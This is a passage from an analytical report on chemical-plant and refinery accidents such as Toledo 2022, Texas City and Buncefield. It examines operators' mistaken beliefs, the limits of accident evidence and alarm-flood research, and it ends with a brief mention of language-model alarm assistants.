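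The refinery's hazard studies missed the incident too. The crude unit's study, which covered the fuel gas drum, dated from March 2019, eight months before the incident. It considered the drum filling with non-flammable amine solution but not with naphtha, much as the outside crew did in 2022. A team reviewing the coker gas plant in February 2020 left out the incident because the drum belonged to the crude unit's study.

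### Relying on people to respond

BP relied on relief valves, automatic furnace trips and operators' responses to alarms to prevent the absorber tower from overflowing. The relief valves protected the tower against high pressure, but liquid could leave through the gas inlet without raising the pressure enough to open them. The furnace trips could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes. The operators were therefore the only real safeguard against the overflow itself.

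The original design included an automatic safeguard that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level in the absorber tower was too high, but a 2016 review removed it on the grounds that the relief valve was enough. The CSB criticises this reliance on human response and quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who points out that companies often blame operators for accidents after assuming in their risk assessments that those operators would respond correctly.

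CSB's own statement of cause, "operators opening valves and removing a flange", is open to a similar objection. It lists the missing safeguards, the decision to keep running and the alarm flood as contributing factors, but these explain more about why the accident happened. The brothers' actions did release the vapour that burned, and the refinery's draining procedure prohibited draining to the ground. But the brothers were probably among those who knew least about where the liquid had come from, and they had no procedure for an overfull fuel gas drum.

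### Changes at the refinery and the Board's recommendations

Cenovus, a Canadian oil company, took full ownership of the refinery in February 2023 and runs it through the Ohio Refining Company. The fuel gas drum now drains to the flare automatically, and a metal plate blocks the sewer drain in normal operation. The naphtha valve to the coker gas plant can open only 41 per cent, which limits the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the old flare drain could carry.

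The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) made four recommendations to the refinery and others to industry bodies on overfilling and the main alarm standard. In December 2024, it closed its recommendation to the refinery on alarms. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for that decision, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

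The recommendation for automatic overfill protection was still open at that point. The refinery had added such safeguards in the crude unit and the coker gas plant, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) on this item states that the Board wants them for every vessel in the refinery.

A third recommendation was for better guidance on abnormal situations, including when to shut down. *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation* (Coyle, 2024) quotes a Board summary according to which the refinery had done everything recommended except treat an unplanned change of crude oil as an abnormal situation. Such a change had set off the evening's upset. The fourth recommendation concerned employees' authority to stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* records that the refinery has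 put a procedure for this into effect, with input from the United Steelworkers union.

When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) released its report, it explained that it had made no recommendations to BP because the company no longer operated the refinery. BP still ran two other US refineries at the time, including Whiting, where a tower was overfilled in December 2005.

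## What the accidents share, and what accident reports can show

At Three Mile Island, Milford Haven, Texas City and Toledo, the people supervising the plant believed something false about it for an hour or more, although evidence against the belief was available, and no automatic system prevented the harm. These accidents were chosen because they share this pattern, so they cannot show how widely it holds. Four shorter cases provide a harder test. At Longford in Australia, no false reading is known. At Buncefield in England, workers were only filling a tank. In Institute, West Virginia, operators had bypassed the safeguard that mattered, and at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, the plant's designers shared the operators' mistake.

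### Four more accidents

On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger broke open at Esso's Longford gas plant. The plant used circulating oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas, and warm oil returning through the exchanger kept it from getting too cold. *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, by Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, describes how condensate, a light liquid, entered the oil leaving the absorbers, vaporised and chilled it. Then the warm oil stopped circulating. According to the engineering firm Worley, the exchanger cooled to about −48°C, far below the temperature its metal was designed for. Employees later testified that it had frosted over, Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) reports. Some of the plant's most senior operations staff were helping to restart the pumps. When warm oil flowed again, it heated the cold metal unevenly, and at 12:26 p.m. the exchanger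 fractured. The explosions and fire killed two people and injured eight. A Royal Commission concluded that the ultimate cause was a failure to give employees the knowledge they needed, according to AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, was receiving petrol by pipeline on the night of 10 December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, states that the level gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank kept filling, so the reading never reached any of the gauge's three alarm levels. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. More than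 250,000 litres had escaped by 6:01, when the vapour exploded. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one.

At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, operators were restarting a unit with a new DCS on 28 August 2008. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) centres on the residue treater, a vessel that broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. An interlock in the control logic kept the feed valve shut until the contents were hot enough for methomyl to decompose as it arrived. The heater had trouble reaching that temperature, so some operators routinely bypassed the interlock for the last few degrees. This time they bypassed it with the vessel nearly empty and unheated, and began feeding at about 4:00 a.m. They expected little methomyl so early in a start-up, but the feed contained up to 40 per cent, nearly twice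 the usual amount. When the temperature rose that evening, the board operator thought the heater was working. A pressure alarm sounded at 10:25 p.m., and the board operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two outside operators to check it. The vessel exploded at 10:33, fatally injuring both.

At Shell's Moerdijk plant on 3 June 2014, operators were warming two reactors full of new catalyst by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. Everyone involved believed the liquid could not react with the catalyst. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, from the Dutch engineers' association KIVI, traces this belief to a 1977 test on an earlier catalyst. Nancy Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* reconstructs the evening from the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). Unsteady flow left patches of catalyst dry, and heat from the reaction built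 up there because no liquid carried it away. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hot spots. The board operator thought the unit was warming too slowly and added heat at about 9:30 p.m. At 10:16 a safety device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and nobody reopened it. Shortly before 10:48 the pressure rose from 7 bar to over 90 within two minutes, and a reactor exploded, injuring two people.

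### The eight cases side by side

In the table, the time available runs from the start of the dangerous condition to the core damage, overflow, fire or explosion. The safeguards for Longford and Moerdijk are inferred from how those accidents unfolded. The other safeguards either existed at some point or are based on what the investigators found or recommended.

| Accident | True state | What the display implied | Cue that contradicted it | Time available | Automatic safeguard |
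|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve open, reactor short of water | Valve shut, too much water | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe | About 2 hours | Emergency injection, if left running |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Outlet valve shut, column full | Valve open, level steady | Next column empty | About 5 hours | Feed trip on a separate level sensor |
| Longford, 1998 | Exchanger too cold to warm safely | No known false reading | Ice on the exchanger | Part of a morning | Block on warm oil while the metal is too cold |
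| Texas City, 2005 | Tower filling to 158 feet | About 8 feet and falling | Feed entering, outlet shut | 3 h 23 min | Feed trip on a separate level sensor |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Tank filling to the top | Level constant, below the alarms | Constant level during a delivery | 2 h 32 min | High-level switch, with its padlock |
| Institute, 2008 | Concentrated methomyl decomposing | Heater warming the solvent | Laboratory results up to eight times the limit | 18½ hours | Temperature interlock, if not bypassed |
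| Moerdijk, 2014 | Liquid reacting with dry catalyst | Slow warming, normal fluctuations | Flow to one reactor twice near zero | 1 h 52 min | Heating trip on low liquid flow |
| Toledo, 2022 | Naphtha filling the fuel gas drum | High level of an unidentified liquid | Two level instruments far apart | 65 min | Valve closure on high level in the absorber tower |

The accidents were harder to stop than they look from the times. At Institute, the crew had only eight minutes after the first alarm that directly indicated the danger. At Moerdijk, the temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the explosion.

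False flow readings recurred in these accidents. At Milford Haven, Texas City and Institute, the control system showed flow through a line that a closed valve was blocking. At Institute, the line carried steam to the residue treater's heater, and the only explanations CSB could find for the reading were a faulty or badly calibrated instrument or a misaligned vent valve. A mass or energy balance that relies on one such meter can therefore mislead even an operator who makes no mistakes.

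At Buncefield, supervisors could not do a proper mass balance because the control room had no display of the flow in the pipeline supplying the fuel, or even of whether it was running. That pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion. If all of that went into Tank 912, the tank gained about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between the gauge sticking and the overflow. A steady level was also possible during a delivery, because a tank could supply road tankers while filling from a pipeline.

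A computer could have checked for this. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data. The Joint Research Centre says a similar function was already installed but was not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night. These may be different features, but by either account the depot was not using a remedy that existed.

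### Different ways of being wrong

The operators at Milford Haven, Texas City and Buncefield had instruments that gave false readings, and the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. In all four accidents, a second instrument that worked on a different principle could have corrected the operators' mistaken beliefs.

More accurate instruments would have helped the crew at Institute less. The temperature in the residue treater really was rising, but the heat came from decomposing methomyl, not the heater. The crew had also found no methomyl crystals in the centrifuges upstream. Either the reactor had made no methomyl, in which case the residue treater was safe, or the methomyl had stayed dissolved and was on its way there. Laboratory results could have shown which, but the day shift did not pass them on and the crew did not review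 them. The operators at Three Mile Island also read a rising water level correctly but misunderstood its cause.

At Toledo, the board operators were wrong about which routes were open, and the outside operators were wrong about what was in the drum. A current diagram of open and closed routes would have helped the board operators, and a radio message about the naphtha would have helped the outside operators.

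Longford and Moerdijk do not fit the pattern of misread displays well, although both crews had wrong mental models of how the plant would respond. The staff at Longford could see the ice but did not understand what warm oil would do to such cold metal. At Moerdijk the operators' belief matched the company's, so reading the screens more carefully would probably not have changed their minds until very late.

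Buncefield is also awkward because the supervisors may have had no definite belief about Tank 912. They relied on alarms to control filling, and their single screen could fully show only one tank at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. There is also evidence that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Not paying attention to a tank is different from wrongly believing that it has room, although the result was the same.

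### The cases that never became accidents

All eight cases ended badly, and that limits what they can establish. A plant manager would want to know how often a misreading leads to an accident:

P(accident | misreading) = P(misreading | accident) × P(accident) / P(misreading)

The vertical bar means "given". Accident reports mainly help estimate the first term on the right, how often accidents involve a misreading. They provide almost no information about P(misreading), which includes all the times an operator was wrong and nothing happened. Suppose operators across an industry misread their plants 10,000 times a year, correct themselves 9,990 times, and have ten accidents. Investigators could find a misreading in all ten accidents, even though the chance that any one misreading leads to an accident is one in a thousand.

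Some collections contain only cases selected to make a point. HSE's *Case studies*, which includes Milford Haven, lists accidents that illustrate the importance of technical safeguards and summarises what was missing in each. A reader who counted the missing safeguards in that list would learn little about how often the same safeguards are missing in plants that run safely.

Slow failures without an explosion are also easy to leave out. The Dutch Safety Board's *Emission of ethylene oxide at Shell Moerdijk* describes how more than 27 tonnes of this very hazardous gas escaped unnoticed over about two months in 2015 and 2016. The leak averaged about 17 kilograms an hour. A 1 per cent meter error on a stream of 2 tonnes an hour is 20 kilograms an hour, so a mass balance might well not have revealed the leak. The eight accidents make the mass balance look more powerful than it is because their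 imbalances were large and fast.

A few records include cases that did not end in an accident. At Texas City, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of 19 recorded start-ups, and only one of those ended in an explosion. At Buncefield, the gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in about three months before the accident. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the contractor.

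One overflow in 15 instances of a stuck gauge is the closest these cases come to a failure rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from well under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent, even if the 15 were a fair sample. They probably were not, because operators have much more time to notice a stuck gauge when the tank is half empty.

The same records help explain why successful corrections are hard to find. The COMAH Competent Authority found that supervisors often did not log faults they fixed quickly, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Each correction prevented a spill that night but removed a reason to repair the gauge. The recoveries at Davis-Besse in 1977 and Toledo in 2019 are well documented largely because investigators later looked for precursors to a worse accident. No count of such recoveries exists for these plants, so the eight cases cannot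 show that operators are generally poor at detecting false readings.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in an experiment published in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias remained.

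Like the participants who knew the result, investigators know how the accident ended. They know which of several hundred readings mattered, and a table of the cues that contradicted the operators' understanding leaves out the rest. Leveson treats phrases such as "he could have" and "she should have" in accident reports as signs of hindsight bias, and recommends asking why an action made sense to the person at the time.

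That is a good starting point, but it should not excuse every missed cue. A fairer test is how much the cue should have changed the operator's mind:

odds of danger after the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue in a dangerous plant / chance of the cue in a safe one)

At Moerdijk, unstable levels and repeated alarms had also occurred in earlier start-ups that ended safely. If such alarms appeared in every dangerous start-up and in nine out of ten safe ones, they would be only about 1.1 times as common in dangerous start-ups, and would barely change prior odds of danger of one in a thousand. The rising temperature at Institute was similarly weak evidence, because a working heater would have produced it too.

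The empty splitter at Milford Haven and the disagreement between the two level instruments at Toledo were far stronger evidence, because both would have been very unlikely if the operators' beliefs had been true. In those two cases the information was arguably good enough to act on, though the crews still needed time and a suitable display to use it.

Gaps in the records make it hard to judge what people knew. Control systems store readings and commands but usually not what an operator was looking at. Leveson found no explanation in the Dutch report of why nobody noticed the closed gas outlet, and no detailed description of the control room displays. At Institute, staff could not say who had decided to feed the unheated vessel. Some had worked 18-hour shifts, but the CSB could not determine whether fatigue had affected their decisions.

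Legal disputes also affect the record. British regulators could not publish the underlying causes of Buncefield until criminal proceedings ended, about five years after the explosion. Bayer claimed that many of its documents contained protected transport security information. Its president later admitted to Congress that the company had made this claim partly to prevent a public debate about methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical stored at the site.

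### Would better equipment have made the beliefs irrelevant?

One could accept every misreading in the table and still deny that misreading was decisive. At Texas City, the same overflow would probably have killed far fewer people, perhaps none, if BP had put the trailers elsewhere. Proper maintenance would have kept the gauge at Buncefield working. An automatic trip would have stopped the feed at Milford Haven whatever the operators thought. On this view, companies should spend their money on siting, repairs and trips, and worry less about how operators interpret the process.

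The objection is largely right about prevention. A trip is usually a better remedy than a clearer display because it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. Leveson similarly argues about Moerdijk that people faced with something unusual first try to work out what is happening, so the shutdown should be automatic if there is no time for that.

The argument is weaker as a claim about causes, because an accident can have several necessary conditions, and removing any one of them would prevent the accident. Moving the trailers would have saved lives at Texas City, but lives would also have been saved if the operators had known the true level, and neither fact makes the other irrelevant.

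It also assumes that safeguards are independent of what people believe. In half of the eight cases, the safeguard in the table's last column was already there or once had been. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the injection because they thought the system was too full. Operators at Institute bypassed the interlock because they had learned from earlier start-ups that the heater fell short of the required temperature and that the methomyl's own heat would make up the difference. A password should have prevented this, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems. At Buncefield, the people who installed and tested the high-level switch misunderstood what its padlock was for. At Toledo, reviewers removed the automatic valve closure because they thought a relief valve was enough.

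The important beliefs are therefore often those of engineers and contractors. In Bayer's 2005 hazard review, the team assumed that the interlocks were always active and that operators followed the written steps. The team spent roughly two hours on each of 37 sections of the process, working about six hours a day for 12 days. Shell's designers expected a runaway reaction at Moerdijk to reach only about 74°C and a few bar, so they did not provide protection against anything much worse.

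The Institute accident also shows how an interlock can correct a false belief. The steam valve was closed, so clean solvent in the residue treater would never have reached the required temperature. If the interlock had been active, the feed valve would have stayed shut, and the crew would have had to find out why the heater was not working.

### Perrow, Hopkins and Leveson

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions are unplanned and hard to see, and tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack to absorb it. Perrow predicted accidents in which several small failures combine in ways that nobody can follow at the time, and he warned that extra safeguards can create new interactions. Three Mile Island and Milford Haven fit this theory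 well, as does Moerdijk, where a device meant to keep liquid out of the flare also trapped the gas.

Buncefield does not match the kind of accident Perrow considered inevitable. Pumping petrol into a tank is a simple process, and two broken safeguards explain the overflow. Perrow's theory allows for ordinary component failures, so Buncefield does not refute it, but the theory explains little about that accident. Texas City is also a poor fit. The filling was just as simple, and a cheap automatic trip would very probably have stopped it, so it is hard to argue that the accident was inevitable.

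In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the Longford accident was preventable and blames organisational failures, including ignored warnings, poor communication and auditing, and a failure to learn from experience. If he is right, investigators of similar accidents should find earlier warnings inside the company, and in these cases they usually did. The warnings included 14 stuck readings at Buncefield, earlier start-ups at Texas City and a near miss at Toledo. Before the Moerdijk accident, a Shell plant of the same design at Nanhai in China had a runaway reaction far hotter than the designers expected, and nobody revised the assumptions.

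A recent review of Longford by the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) supports the same explanation. It lists a missing hazard study, poor alarm management and incomplete investigation of incidents, along with poor plant performance that nobody challenged after Esso centralised its engineering support. Clarke (2000) reports in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that Esso had moved its engineers to Melbourne in 1992.

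Hopkins considers these failures typical of organisations. If so, many plants that never explode have them too, and the failures are a poor basis for predicting which plant will have an accident. They are more useful for explaining why a known fault stays unrepaired for months.

In Leveson's account, operators, managers and computers all act on a process model, a picture of the state of whatever they control. Accidents often follow when that picture is wrong, commonly because feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed. The theory also predicts trouble when people working on the same task have different pictures, as at Toledo and Texas City. The theory applies outside the control room too. A diagram in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016), for example, shows that defect reports did not pass from the control room supervisor to the operations manager.

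Leveson's theory, in its broadest form, is almost impossible to contradict. It holds that every accident has the same root cause, an inadequate structure of safety controls, so any accident can count as proof. The narrower claim about feedback is more informative, but Longford is the hardest accident for it to explain. The staff could see the ice but did not know what the cold had done to the metal. A better temperature display might not have helped anyone who did not know how cold the metal could safely get. Feedback explains Longford only if it also includes what hazard studies and training should have taught the staff.

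## Alarm loads and display designs: plant surveys and simulator tests

Accident reports cannot show how busy a control room is on an ordinary day, because investigators study it after something has gone wrong. Alarm logs are better evidence of the alarm load, because a distributed control system (DCS) can record every alarm whether or not an accident follows. Researchers have collected these logs, questioned operators, and tested alarm lists and displays on simulators.

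### Counting alarms in working plants

After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems in British chemical and power plants. Bransby and Jenkinson presented the results in *Alarming performance* (1998). They visited 15 plants and surveyed 96 control room operators, according to Human Factors 101. Campbell Brown's *Synopsis* (1997), a BP summary of a conference where Bransby gave interim findings, lists four refineries, five chemical plants and three power stations among the sites.

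At some sites alarms arrived more than once every two minutes on average. Process upsets caused floods of alarms. Many alarms were repeats or came from equipment that was out of service, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". Later sources give different figures for the overall average. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives five per ten minutes for an HSE study, presumably this one. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, cites the same survey for an industry average of two to four.

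HSE holds that every alarm should have a defined response. Foord reports in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* that Bransby and Jenkinson very rarely found a site that had written one down for each alarm, the exception being a nuclear power station. Foord also reprints the story that opens their report, which they invented from real events and from behaviour they saw during one plant trip. In the story, an operator silences alarms for 20 minutes without looking at the alarm list. When he opens it, he finds eight pages and misses a high-level alarm in the middle of the fifth.

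The survey report also included a questionnaire on which operators sort each alarm into one of five categories, from needing action to being a nuisance. Atkinson tested whether operators agree when they use it. Thirteen qualified operators went through the same 90-minute simulator exercise and rated the same 28 alarms, and six rated 23 alarms in another exercise. Atkinson measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

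α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The two exercises gave 0.18 and 0.20, so the operators disagreed about four-fifths as much as if they had rated at random. All 13 thought one alarm needed action, but on another, two chose "action" and five chose "little use". The disagreement may be partly due to the questionnaire's overlapping categories or to alarms that were ambiguous. Either way, a company that deletes alarms because a few operators find them useless may delete some that their colleagues rely on.

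The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of process companies, universities and suppliers including Honeywell, later collected alarm logs from its members. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) covers 90 months of data from 37 consoles. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. But every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 60 per cent had at least one with more than 100.

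Peak rates bore little relation to how thoroughly engineers had reviewed a console's alarms, although Hewitt and Andow credit such reviews with large improvements during normal operation. If the 90 months are the sum of the consoles' separate records, each console's record covers about ten weeks. Some consoles without a high peak may not have had a major upset in that time. The members had joined a consortium on this subject, so other plants may well have been worse.

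A plant can receive far more alarms during an upset than on an ordinary day. Hopkins, quoted by Human Factors 101, wrote that Longford's operators received at least three or four hundred alarms a day. In one earlier incident there, Esso counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, more than twice the 3,712 that the Toledo console received in 12 hours on the day of the fire. Lloyd's Register compared some 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships with the targets that refineries use, and also found too many alarms during upsets.

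### Where the limits come from

Most of those targets go back to EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999. The current edition, the fourth, is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The 1999 guide set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and described two as manageable and five as probably too demanding. In the first ten minutes after an upset, fewer than ten alarms are manageable, between 20 and 100 are "hard to cope with", and above 100 the operator will very likely give up on the alarm system.

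ISA-18.2 uses similar values. It allows one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. IChemE published a definition in which a flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. Emerson, a maker of control systems, says that companies' performance reports often copy their targets directly from EEMUA 191.

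Atkinson traces EEMUA 191 largely to the HSE survey. But a plant survey can establish only how many alarms operators receive, not how many they can handle. Atkinson also shows how a rough figure became a target. Bransby and Jenkinson turned the questionnaire answers into a score, using weights they called "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 suggested a score below 2.0, with a warning that this figure came from experience, not theory. The third edition repeated the figure without the warning.

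The ASM Consortium says that people can analyse and react to only about ten alarms in ten minutes. The Center for Operator Performance, an American group of plant owners and suppliers, had researchers at Louisiana State University test such limits on a simulator. The first participants were students, who ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They answered alarms equally quickly at rates of one, two, five and ten per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20.

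The researchers then tested working refinery operators and pipeline controllers for 60 minutes at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. These professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. A simple calculation shows why:

workload = alarms per second × seconds per alarm

At 15 alarms per ten minutes, the result is 15/600 × 19, or 0.48, so alarms took up about half the operator's time. At 30 it is 30/600 × 26, or 1.3. Above 1, alarms arrive faster than one person can deal with them, and here about seven more would go unanswered every ten minutes. (This assumes that the 26 seconds were all working time. If they included waiting, the backlog would grow more slowly.)

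On this evidence, the limit of ten is cautious. However, the participants had no other work, whereas a board operator in an upset also has to adjust valves and answer the radio. The researchers measured how quickly people dealt with each alarm, and responding to individual alarms is easier than working out that 20 of them have one cause. The professionals were no faster than the students at ten alarms per ten minutes, but about twice as fast at 20.

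### One bad day in a monthly average

On 19 September 2022, the day before the fire, the Toledo console received 9.46 alarms an hour, and only one of the day's 144 ten-minute periods had more than ten. On 20 September it received 254.5 an hour, 27 times as many, and 99 of the ten-minute periods were in alarm flood. The table compares these days with two of the monthly figures in CSB's report. Its last row shows a hypothetical month with 29 days like the 19th and one like the 20th.

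| Period | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods in flood |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| July 2022 (start-up after maintenance) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September 2022 | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September 2022 | 254.50 | 68.75% |
| Invented month | 17.6 | 3.0% |

In the typical performance report Emerson describes, the targets are fewer than 12 alarms an hour and less than 1 per cent of the time in flood, but the company has to act only if the figures exceed 18 an hour or 5 per cent. The invented month misses both targets but stays below both action limits, even though it includes the day of the fire. The monthly figures would have given a manager more reason to worry about July.

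One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, and the target allows all of them to fall in one shift. The target also counts ten-minute periods, not alarms, so a period with 11 alarms counts the same as one with 281, the worst at Toledo. Suppose a console runs at February's hourly rate and has only one flood, which lasts seven hours at 100 alarms per ten minutes. It would meet both targets, averaging 11.4 alarms an hour and spending 0.97 per cent of the month in flood.

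Many companies also set a maximum of ten alarms in any ten-minute period. The seven-hour flood would exceed that limit, but all 37 of the ASM Consortium's consoles exceeded it too. Exceeding the limit therefore does not show whether a console had a brief burst of alarms or a flood that lasted all day.

CSB therefore recommended that ISA, which publishes ISA-18.2, add targets to the standard for the number of alarm floods, their duration, the number of alarms in each and the peak alarm rate. At a minimum, it wants a limit on the peak rate. The refinery's new alarm policy of June 2023 also lacked such targets. CSB recommended that the refinery adopt EEMUA's limits for upsets and stop relying on a monthly average alone.

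### Remedies and the warnings they can hide

The basic remedy is to review every configured alarm and delete those that require no response. Plants have many such alarms. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7 per cent of alarms led an operator to act. One risk is deleting a useful alarm. Another is that operators take silence to mean that all is well, as the board operator at Texas City did. The more they trust the reduced system, the more a missing or broken alarm will mislead them.

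Priorities help operators choose which alarm to answer. EEMUA 191 recommends giving high priority to 5 per cent of alarms, medium to 15 and low to 80, plus about 20 critical alarms. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform where half of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, so the ranking did not help operators choose among them. Even a sensible ranking fails if too many alarms arrive at once. At Toledo the fuel gas drum's level alarm had high priority and its own colour, but it competed with 55 alarms in seven minutes. Ranking also draws attention away from low-priority alarms. The professionals in the Louisiana tests kept up with important alarms by spending less time on the others, and an engineer setting priorities in advance cannot know which minor alarm operators will need in order to understand a major one.

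Deadbands reduce repeated alarms, but they can hide a second rise. With a limit of 85 per cent and a deadband of 5 points, the alarm sounds at 85 and cannot sound again until the level has dropped below 80. If the level rises to 86, falls to 81 and then climbs to 99, the alarm sounds during the first rise but not during the second, more dangerous one.

A delay makes the system wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before sounding an alarm, in case the reading returns to normal by itself. Losing half a minute hardly matters when a large vessel fills over an hour, but it can use up all the time available to respond to a runaway reaction. The temperature alarms at Moerdijk sounded 23 seconds before the explosion, so a 30-second delay would have prevented them from sounding, though they came too late to help anyway.

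Operators at Toledo could shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours. Some plants shelve alarms automatically. In the 1990s Drax, a British power station, shelved any alarm that sounded ten times in five minutes. The first shelving lasted 20 minutes, and the time doubled with each repeat, up to 640 minutes. The alarm list showed shelved alarms in a different colour. At Toledo, the best clue to where the naphtha was going was the alarm for high flow into the fuel gas drum. At the peak of the alarm flood, Drax's rule would have shelved that alarm in less than half a minute.

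More elaborate logic suppresses alarms according to the state of the plant. For example, operators don't need a low outlet pressure alarm from a compressor that is off. This works only if the logic has the right state. The coker gas plant at Toledo was in bypass and supposedly out of use when the board operators sent naphtha into it. If the logic had treated the plant as shut down, as the operators mistakenly did, it could have suppressed the absorber tower's level alarms as the tower was filling.

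Reported reductions from alarm suppression vary widely. Campbell Brown and a colleague tried one product at BP's Grangemouth refinery, where it removed 18 per cent of the alarms in one plant trip and 23.5 per cent in another. The product's supplier described a furnace trip in which it cut the number of alarms from 176 to 14. BP's figures are the safer guide, since a supplier is likely to present its best case.

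CSB concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable, and that the board operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The first claim is probably right. If each of the 203 sources that sounded in the 75 minutes before the fire had done so only once, the console would have received 27 alarms per ten minutes instead of 102. Two board operators shared them, so each would have faced a load that the professionals in Louisiana could handle if they had nothing else to do. But deadbands do not remove every repeat, and deleting only the six most frequent alarms would have left 54 per ten minutes, far above the limit. Reducing the number of alarms also would not have shown the operators that the tower's outlet was shut.

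### Grouped lists and displays that show balances

The Louisiana researchers also compared the usual chronological alarm list, colour-coded by priority, with a display that grouped alarms by priority. At 20 alarms per ten minutes, the students responded significantly faster with the grouped display. The professionals gained less from it, although 80 per cent of them preferred it.

Their experience may explain this, but the two tests also used different mixes of alarms. The students received equal numbers of high, medium and low alarms, so at the fastest rate they saw nearly seven high-priority alarms in ten minutes. The professionals received EEMUA's mix, in which only one or two alarms had high priority even at 30 alarms per ten minutes. Grouping helps little when so few alarms are important. Real alarm floods may have a mix closer to the students', especially at a plant like Milford Haven,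 where most alarms had high priority.

Researchers at Louisiana State University visited three refineries with different control systems and interviewed their console operators for *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*. None of the systems helped with decisions. They displayed data, and operators had to put it together themselves to work out what the plant was doing.

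Ecological interface design tries to show on the screen some of what operators would otherwise have to calculate. Designers first analyse the physical relationships the process must obey, such as conservation of mass and energy, and then display them alongside the individual readings. For a vessel, the screen might show inflow as a bar at the top and outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and leans when more goes in than comes out. The further it leans, the faster the level should be rising. An operator can compare that with the measured level at a glance.

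In laboratory simulators, people using ecological interfaces have detected faults faster, diagnosed causes more accurately and controlled the process better than people using conventional screens. Most of these studies used small, simplified processes. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) describes a much more realistic test, with professional operators on a full-scale simulator of a petrochemical process. The results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. This makes it less likely that the benefit depends on novice operators or simplified processes, but the study tested only one process and one set of displays.

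At Milford Haven, the false flow reading would have made the debutaniser's line on a balance display nearly vertical, and an operator might have trusted that picture more than a page of separate numbers. To find out, researchers would need a harder test, in which they give operators a balance display with a plausible but false flow reading and see whether they notice the error.

Plants have been slow to install even simple versions. After the Texas City accident, CSB recommended that BP give operators there a display of the flows in and out. According to CSB's comparison of the two accidents, no such display revealed the overflow at Toledo 17 years later.

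### Learned and language-model assistants

Campbell Brown describes a 1997 system for an Australian blast furnace that looked for the cause behind a group of alarms. It matched alarm patterns, which engineers had to write in advance, against about 800 root causes and let operators inspect its reasoning. Newer systems learn from data or use a language model, which should let them handle combinations that nobody wrote down.

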